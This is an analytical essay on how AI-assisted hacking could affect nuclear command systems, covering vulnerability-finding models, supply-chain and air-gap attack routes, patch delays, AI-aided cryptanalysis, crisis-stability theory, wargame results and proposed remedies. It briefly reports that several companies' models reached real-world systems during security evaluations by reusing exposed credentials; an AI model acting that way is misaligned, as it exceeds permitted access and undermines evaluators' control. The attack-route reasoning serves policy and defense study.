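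There is less evidence that AI has caused harm than that it could. In early November, British officials said software makers were fixing flaws at a much higher rate, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks and said none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). So far, attackers seem to be using AI mainly to exploit known weaknesses faster and more cheaply.

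### What would carry over to a nuclear network?

No public report describes anyone testing these models against nuclear command equipment, so what follows is inference from the tests above and from what is known about the network.

Isolation is still the largest obstacle. A model must exchange data with a network to work on it, and a Minuteman squadron's cable has no known connection to the internet. The models in AISI's test succeeded partly by running experiments, which requires feedback on each attempt. An intruder who smuggles a program across an air gap on a maintenance laptop might get none, in which case the program would have to work the first time. The model itself would have to stay outside the network, since a 500-gigabyte model file, for example, would take almost a century to cross the Minuteman cable at 1,300 bits per second.

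The isolation has to be real, though. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Specialists ran those evaluations, and some had evidently misjudged what their models could reach.

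Secret designs and rare hardware make an attack on nuclear command systems difficult to rehearse. Ament and colleagues put the price of one Firefox attack at $1,000, but their whole project cost more than $100,000, including the work of building a realistic offline copy of the target, even though Firefox is free to download. An attacker who wanted to practice on a launch control center's computers would first need the computers, or manuals detailed enough to build a copy from. AI could help make sense of stolen manuals or software, but someone would still have to steal them.

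AI doesn't make launch codes easier to guess. A random code has no pattern for a model to find, so guessing it takes as many attempts as before.

Suppliers, support networks and newer commercial software look much more like the network that AISI tested. Intruders had already breached the Kansas City weapons plant and the Air Force's Cloud One platform without needing access to a silo. Cheap attacks also let an intruder try many targets. At $168 a run, attempts on 1,000 small suppliers would cost $168,000, less than the salaries of a few skilled hackers. Real companies differ from Zero Energy, and some have alert defenders, but the intruder could pick whichever supplier proved weakest.

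Getting into a supplier is only one step toward a command system. Suppose that an intruder has a 10 percent chance of breaking into the supplier, a 1 percent chance of getting a tampered program across the air gap, and a 10 percent chance that the program then does what it was meant to do. Multiplying these invented figures gives one chance in 10,000. If AI raises the first figure to 90 percent, the result is

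0.9 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0009

or about one in 1,100. That is nine times worse but still small. Now suppose that engineers replace the air gap with a permanent link for software updates, and the second figure rises to 50 percent. The chance of success becomes 4.5 percent, or fifty times higher again. If this reasoning is right, the connections that designers add during modernization will affect the risk more than the next improvement in AI. The extra connections would also be more dangerous than they were when only a few experts could exploit them.

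### Finding the flaws first

A program's owner can run the same AI search as an intruder and fix the flaws it finds. Anthropic initially restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. The maintainers of Linux, the operating system on most servers, patched more than a thousand flaws in October 2026.

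The Pentagon has paid for similar work. DARPA, its research agency, ran a two-year competition called the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Of the flaws that the organizers planted in widely used open-source programs for the final, the teams' automated systems found 54 and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws, and the average task cost about $152. Another DARPA program, TRACTOR, aims to translate old C code into Rust, a language that rules out many common memory errors. Many older Air Force programs are written in other languages, such as JOVIAL, so TRACTOR would not help with those directly. There is no public report that the Pentagon has used tools from either effort on nuclear command software.

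Old nuclear command code should be a good candidate for an AI search for flaws. Much of it is short, and programmers seldom change it, so they introduce few new flaws and each repair reduces the number left. A model that doesn't need source code could also examine programs whose source code has been lost. The code is secret, so the Pentagon would have to run the model on an isolated, classified computer. An open-weight model would make that fairly easy, although the Pentagon would presumably hesitate to use a Chinese one.

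How much this helps depends on how many of the repairs reach the equipment in time. Suppose a program has 10 exploitable flaws and an intruder has a 30 percent chance of finding each one. If the owner removes a share *d* of them first, the intruder's chance of finding at least one is roughly

1 − (1 − 0.3(1 − *d*))¹⁰

With no repairs, the intruder's chance is 97 percent. If the owner finds and repairs 90 percent of the flaws, it drops to 26 percent. But if the owner finds 90 percent and can install only a third of the repairs before the intruder arrives, *d* is 0.3 and the intruder's chance is still about 90 percent. The owner would also have a long, accurate list of open flaws that would be valuable to steal.

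Nuclear systems probably fall into that last case. Axios points out that even ordinary companies often must test patches and shut systems down to install them. Air Force rules add an independent analysis, called a nuclear safety cross-check, to look for errors and malicious code in the software that could most directly affect a launch. Planners may also have to schedule a missile's maintenance weeks ahead. These delays have a purpose, because a fix can introduce new faults, as the FAB-T engineers found, and a bad patch could disable a whole missile squadron at once.

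Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks this kind of imbalance is general. He argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, so attacks would probably grow while automated defenses struggled to keep up. An intruder can let a model experiment and accept the occasional crash, but the owner of a nuclear network can't. The owner does have the advantage that, unlike Mozilla, it doesn't have to publish its fixes. For custom nuclear software, the patch gap opens only if an intruder obtains the new version. For commercial components in a nuclear system, it opens as soon as their makers release a patch, and the military may still be testing that patch months later.

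AI can help with some of the testing, for example by writing thousands of test cases for a patch overnight. It can't shorten a crew's drive to a silo, and officials would have to decide how far to trust evidence a model produced. Where they can't patch quickly, they can remove a connection or switch off a feature the flaw depends on.

### Encryption

In late 2026, AI also began to produce new results in cryptography. Many systems use RSA, a method whose security depends on how hard it is to split a very large number into its two prime factors. In September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to help factor an 896-bit RSA number, the largest publicly known to have been factored. Some old systems still use 1,024-bit keys, which are not much longer.

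A large quantum computer could break RSA at any practical key length, so governments are moving to quantum-resistant methods, many based on mathematical structures called lattices. On 30 November, Anthropic published a new quantum attack on some lattice problems, which an internal Claude model had found. In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group concluded that the attack doesn't break the American standards for quantum-resistant cryptography. The panel expected the attack to improve but still advised organizations to continue moving to quantum-resistant methods.

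That same week, US officials urged a faster switch because of separate discoveries about encryption now in use, The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The discoveries are unpublished, so outsiders can't assess them.

No public source connects any of these results to nuclear codes. The encryption that the Air Force added to the Minuteman network between 1973 and 1975 almost certainly didn't use RSA, which its inventors published in 1977, and the methods in use today are secret. The sealed codes that crews compare with an emergency action message don't depend on factoring. Any effect on nuclear command would probably come through the digital signatures on commercial software and updates, many of which use RSA. An intruder who could forge a supplier's signature wouldn't need to steal its signing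 key, as Stuxnet's makers did, or break into its update system, as the SolarWinds intruders did.

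## How would a suspected intrusion affect decisions in a crisis?

During a confrontation between nuclear-armed states, technicians on one side may find signs that someone has broken into their command network. They may not know who it was, or whether the intruder meant to spy or to disable something. The signs could also come from an ordinary fault. The country's leaders would still have to decide how far to trust the warnings they receive and their ability to send orders. There is no public record of this happening in a nuclear crisis, so the evidence comes from theory and wargames.

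### Showing missiles, hiding hacks

Nuclear deterrence works by persuading an opponent that an attack would bring unbearable retaliation. A state can display its nuclear weapons without weakening them much, because an enemy who knows about a missile still can't reliably stop it. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) notes that Soviet leaders, who were secretive about almost everything else, paraded their missiles through Red Square and let satellites photograph their missile and submarine bases.

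Secret access to an enemy's network loses its value when the enemy learns of it, because the enemy then knows there is a flaw to find and close. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem. The attacker can use its access to fight a war but can't easily use it as a threat to avoid one. Meanwhile, the enemy keeps relying on a deterrent that may no longer work.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could lead to war. States A and B dispute territory worth 100 points. Both expect that a war would win A half of it and do each side 20 points' worth of damage, including the risk of nuclear escalation. A will accept any settlement that gives it at least 30 points (50 − 20), and B will concede up to 70, so both would accept any deal in that range. Suppose that A then breaks into B's command network and comes to believe that a war would win it 95 points. A will demand at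 least 75 (95 − 20), but B doesn't know about the break-in and still won't concede more than 70. If A revealed its access, B would have good reason to concede more, but B could also repair the network and take back the concession.

The United States sought this kind of advantage during the Cold War through a secret program called Canopy Wing. An East German intelligence officer obtained documents describing ways to block Soviet communications immediately before an attack and to issue false commands using computer-simulated voices. Gartzke and Lindsay acknowledge that the details are sketchy, and there is no public evidence that the methods would have worked.

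The effect on a crisis depends on what the target detects and whether it can repair the damage. Gartzke and Lindsay predict the following outcomes:

| What the target detects | If there is no intrusion | If there is an intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Deterrence holds | Higher risk of war, because only the attacker knows that the balance has changed |
| An intrusion it can't fix | The opponent can bluff, or the target feels pressure to strike first | The attacker can coerce the target, or the target feels pressure to strike first |
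| An intrusion it fixes | Growing mistrust | Growing mistrust |

The theory is least definite when the target has noticed an intrusion but can't fix it. The target's leaders might back down because they have learned that they are weaker than they thought, or they might strike while they still can. A false positive from their own detection software would put them under the same pressure as a real break-in. An opponent could also plant false signs of an intrusion to gain leverage.

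Gartzke and Lindsay thought the danger was greatest between a strong state and a weak one, such as the United States and North Korea. The strong state is more likely to break into the other's systems unnoticed, and the weak one may then risk war believing that its weapons still work. Even so, they expected cyber operations to raise an already tiny risk of nuclear war only slightly.

Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, listed 21 ways in which cyber operations could lead to nuclear escalation. Most require leaders to misread events or reason badly under pressure. Lindsay considered the commitment problem the most dangerous because both sides can reason correctly from what they know and still choose war, but stressed that all 21 were very unlikely.

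The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the attacker would trust its own hack. An attacker can't rehearse on the real network, and the target may switch to reserve equipment when fighting starts. A cautious government would hesitate to risk nuclear retaliation by relying on such a hack, but an overconfident one might take the risk. Lindsay lists overconfidence as a separate path to war.

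### Spying that looks like an attack

An attack that the target notices can also be dangerous if the target misunderstands its purpose. In *Escalation Through Entanglement*, Acton (2018) examined attacks on command and warning systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. *Entanglement* is the general term for overlap between the two kinds of force.

American early-warning systems also help defend against conventional missiles. Acton argues that China or Russia would therefore have strong incentives to attack them in a conventional war, and that even limited strikes could weaken the United States' ability to detect a nuclear attack. American leaders might conclude that a nuclear strike was coming, since an enemy planning one would want to disable these systems first. Acton calls this "misinterpreted warning".

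Leaders might also escalate because they fear losing their chance to destroy enemy nuclear weapons before they are launched. Acton later added a preface clarifying that such an attempt against China or Russia would almost certainly fail. It could still tempt leaders, because the United States openly plans for it and politicians may not realize how poorly it would work.

A cyber intrusion is harder to interpret than a bomb because mapping a command network and disabling it involve much the same methods, and an intruder who begins by spying can add a destructive program later. Stuxnet, as Lindsay notes, began as reconnaissance. A state might even spy defensively, only to confirm that its opponent's deterrent works, but the technicians who found the code would have no way of knowing that.

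Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, argues that unintended escalation is most likely where nuclear and conventional forces share a few large hubs, such as data-processing centers, because an attack on one hub can seriously harm both. Spreading the work over many small sites limits that harm, but it also makes the network more complex and accidents more likely. These hypotheses come from network theory, and there are no real cases to test them on.

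The concern extends beyond the United States. Carnegie, a Washington think tank, had Russian and Chinese teams study the problem, and its report on their work also describes entanglement as increasing the risk of inadvertent escalation.

Kroenig and Massa (2021), in *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?*, reject much of this reasoning. They doubt that a leader would deliberately start a nuclear war because conventional attacks had damaged some nuclear forces or command systems. They call the usual "use it or lose it" argument a false dilemma because leaders almost always have other options. (A leader could disperse mobile missiles, for instance, or seek a ceasefire.) They also found that nuclear-armed states had used and threatened dual-purpose systems during the Cold War, the 1991 Gulf War and the India–Pakistan rivalry without any leader choosing nuclear escalation.

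Their point about other options is a strong reply to "use it or lose it", since firing first at a country with missile submarines at sea would invite the retaliation the leader fears. It is a weaker reply to misinterpreted warning, where leaders believe the other side has already decided on a nuclear strike. The historical evidence is also weaker than it seems, because in none of the three cases did one nuclear power disable another's warning satellites or command network during a war. The lack of such a case also weakens the more general evidence, which Schneider reviews, that cyber operations seldom make crises more violent.

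### What 580 wargame players did

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) tested how people respond to such threats. They ran the same wargame with 580 players in 115 teams, mostly at American universities and military colleges, but also online and in Norway, Argentina and Thailand. Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of an imaginary nuclear-armed state. In the first scenario, an equally strong neighbor stirred up an uprising in a border region and declared the region its own. In the second, the neighbor invaded and was considering a preemptive nuclear strike. The teams had about three hours for both scenarios and wrote a plan for each, choosing from 16 kinds of action.

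The researchers randomly assigned the teams to four groups. Teams in the first group had a cyberweapon that was highly likely to cut off the neighbor's ability to launch nuclear weapons. Teams in the second learned from intelligence reports that the neighbor had such a weapon to use against them. The third group faced both conditions, and a control group faced neither.

| Group | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used the cyberweapon, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
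|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberweapon only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Cyberweapon and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | Had none | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Had none | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 9 percent of teams did, and all of them had the cyberweapon. Fear of being hacked did not lead any team to strike first. Among players whose team had only the vulnerability, 60 percent in the first scenario and 48 percent in the second said it had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their own weapons would work.

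The cyberweapon made players bolder. The descriptions of the weapon and the vulnerability contained almost the same warnings about uncertainty, but players tended to trust the weapon and play down the vulnerability. Some planned to patch the vulnerability even though they had been told they couldn't locate it. In the second scenario, 43 teams described plans to disable the neighbor's nuclear forces, and 39 of those plans included a cyberattack on its command network. A little over 30 percent of the teams without a cyberweapon included one in their plans anyway.

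Mutual vulnerability restrained the players only while the stakes were fairly low. In the first scenario, 45 percent of the teams that had the cyberweapon and no vulnerability of their own used it. Teams that were also vulnerable used it about half as often. By the second scenario, the vulnerable teams no longer showed this restraint.

Some teams responded to the vulnerability by automating launches or giving lower-level commanders authority to launch, to protect their ability to retaliate. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command network. Under such an order, a commander who mistook a loose circuit card for a cyberattack could start a nuclear war.

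Researchers can use a wargame to see how the same or similar people respond when one fact changes, and the players' plans and comments give some idea of why. A wargame also seems to hold people's attention better than a questionnaire. When researchers compared an online version of the game with a survey that used the same scenario, 97.5 percent of players and 73 percent of survey respondents correctly answered a comprehension question about their situation.

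But a wargame can't show how likely real leaders are to use nuclear weapons. Nobody in the game could die, and only 16 percent of the players reported nuclear expertise. Each scenario was a single move without a live opponent, so no team had to face the consequences of its plan. The states were equally strong, and the cyberweapon was much more effective than Schneider and colleagues thought a real one would be.

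The groups were also small. If each had about 28 teams in the second scenario, 21 percent is six teams and 11 percent is three. The zeros are less conclusive than they look, too. If vulnerable teams had a 10 percent chance of using nuclear weapons, 28 of them would still all refrain about one time in twenty:

0.9²⁸ ≈ 0.05

In the experiment, the vulnerable teams learned only that an enemy could stop them from launching. They weren't told that their screens might show an attack that wasn't happening, so the finding that vulnerability encourages restraint may not apply to false warnings.

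*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes a later experiment that the center ran in early 2023. The players had at least ten years of national security experience, and the researchers varied what the players knew about a rival power's use of AI. The rival's level of AI had no observable effect on their strategy. This suggests that experienced people don't react strongly to every new technology a rival has, but the experiment didn't test responses to a suspected intrusion.

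### How far should a leader believe an alarm?

A suspected intrusion can change the meaning of an alarm even if the intruder has altered nothing. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a president's advisers put the chance of a nuclear attack on a given day at 1 in 100,000. A real attack always triggers the alarm, and on a day without an attack the alarm goes off falsely one time in a million. If it sounds, the probability of a real attack is

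0.00001 / (0.00001 + 0.99999 × 0.000001) ≈ 0.91

or about 91 percent. Now suppose that technicians have found suspicious code in the warning network, and the advisers think the chance of a false alarm is one in a hundred. The probability becomes

0.00001 / (0.00001 + 0.99999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.001

or about 0.1 percent.

A president who believed the lower figure would wait, and so would not retaliate against a faked attack. But if the missiles were real, the president would see the same alarm and assign it the same 0.1 percent probability. An enemy planning a surprise attack might therefore want the defenders to find a few traces of an intrusion. Schneider considers attacks on trust in data the most dangerous kind, because even small manipulations could make operators doubt everything they see.

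The president would also have to consider that an enemy might have broken into the network to prepare for a real strike. If the discovery made the advisers think an attack was a hundred times more likely, raising their estimate to 1 in 1,000, the alarm would then imply about a 9 percent chance of attack. Reasonable advisers could disagree about both numbers, and they would have only minutes to resolve the disagreement.

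A second source that the intruder hasn't reached would help much more than a better estimate. Suppose that radars with separate communication lines would falsely confirm the alarm only one time in a thousand. The chance that both sources are wrong is then 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000. If the radars also show missiles, the original odds of attack now imply about a 50 percent chance that the attack is real. If they show none when missiles should be in view, the president has good reason to dismiss the alarm. Officers relied on the same kind of check during past false alarms, and Schneider writes that people have so far tended to be overly cautious about such warnings.

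Even 91 percent might not justify a launch. If a president thought that starting a nuclear war by mistake would be 100 times worse than losing the silo-based missiles by waiting, launching would make sense only if the probability of attack, *p*, satisfied

*p* > 100 × (1 − *p*)

which means that *p* must be above about 99 percent. By that standard, the president should have waited even before anyone suspected an intrusion.

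### Would the proposed remedies help?

**Ending launch on warning** would remove the deadline that makes a suspected intrusion so dangerous. Leaders could wait for evidence that a hacker can't fake, such as nuclear explosions on their territory. The change would reduce the United States' risk of launching by mistake even if no other country believed it had been made.

If a government gives up launch on warning, a real attack could destroy most of its missiles in their silos. Submarines at sea could still retaliate, but only if somebody with authority survived and could reach them. Blair doubted that Cold War command systems could ensure this. An intruder who had weakened the surviving communication links would make waiting even riskier. The case for giving up launch on warning is therefore strongest if the government also invests in communications that would survive an attack.

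**Taking missiles off alert** physically delays a launch rather than relying on a promise to wait. For example, if technicians left the maintenance safety pins in every missile, neither a panicked president nor a forged order could launch them within a few minutes.

The Obama administration considered and rejected lower alert levels in its 2010 review of nuclear policy. It argued that in a crisis an enemy would have an incentive to attack before the missiles were ready again. Crews driving out to the silos to prepare them might also look like the first step of an American attack. The wargame gives this objection some support, since 81 percent of all teams put their nuclear forces on alert in the second scenario. A government that suspected an intruder in its network might do so even earlier, in case it later lost the ability. De-alerting would thus be less dependable in a crisis, when people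 most want it, than as a protection against accidents in peacetime.

**Pledges not to attack command networks** have a partial precedent in the arms control agreements of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with the satellites that each used to check the other's compliance. A state can usually tell if someone has disabled its satellite, but it may never find a program hidden in its command network. Gartzke and Lindsay see serious obstacles to monitoring and enforcing a ban on attacking these networks, and Lindsay argues that it would require states to promise not to deceive one another in a field that depends on deception.

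Even if governments sincerely pledged not to sabotage each other's nuclear command systems, few would give up spying on an enemy's nuclear forces, and defenders can't easily tell the two apart. Schneider and colleagues warn that a norm of restraint may be hard to reach, because most of the wargame teams with a cyberweapon used it once the crisis became severe.

A pledge could still be useful inside a government by requiring a senior official to approve any operation near a nuclear network. Acton similarly argues that the only feasible starting point is for each state to act alone, especially by making sure its war planners and weapons buyers consider the risk of escalation. Schneider and colleagues propose that individual states also build networks with fewer central hubs and more alternative routes, which would make attackers less sure that a hack would work. Their experiment suggests that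 such doubt encourages restraint.

Crisis hotlines let leaders ask about a suspicious event before they respond to it. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, and the two governments set up a direct link the following year. In *Lost Signals*, Murphy (2026) asks whether leaders can still trust such links in a crisis. The Institute for Security and Technology, which published Murphy's work, also runs CATALINK, a project to build a resilient global communications system to prevent conflict and escalation.

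To survive a cyberattack, a hotline would need equipment and routes separate from the networks an intruder might already have entered. It would also need a way to prove who was speaking, since AI can now imitate a leader's voice. A simple text link with strong authentication would be easier to protect than video.

Even when a communication link works, the other side may not answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the American defense secretary, according to the Pentagon. If the other side does answer, a denial by itself is weak evidence, because a guilty government would also deny an intrusion. Information that the recipient can check, such as the time and path of a planned rocket launch, is more useful.

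A 1971 agreement gives Washington and Moscow a reason to use the line for this purpose. They promised to notify each other immediately of signs of interference with their missile-warning systems or related communications if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war. A government that suspected the other side of the intrusion might hesitate to call, because calling would reveal to the intruder that the intrusion had been noticed and that the warning network might be impaired. But if a third party had broken in, a call might be the quickest way for both governments to learn that neither was preparing to attack.
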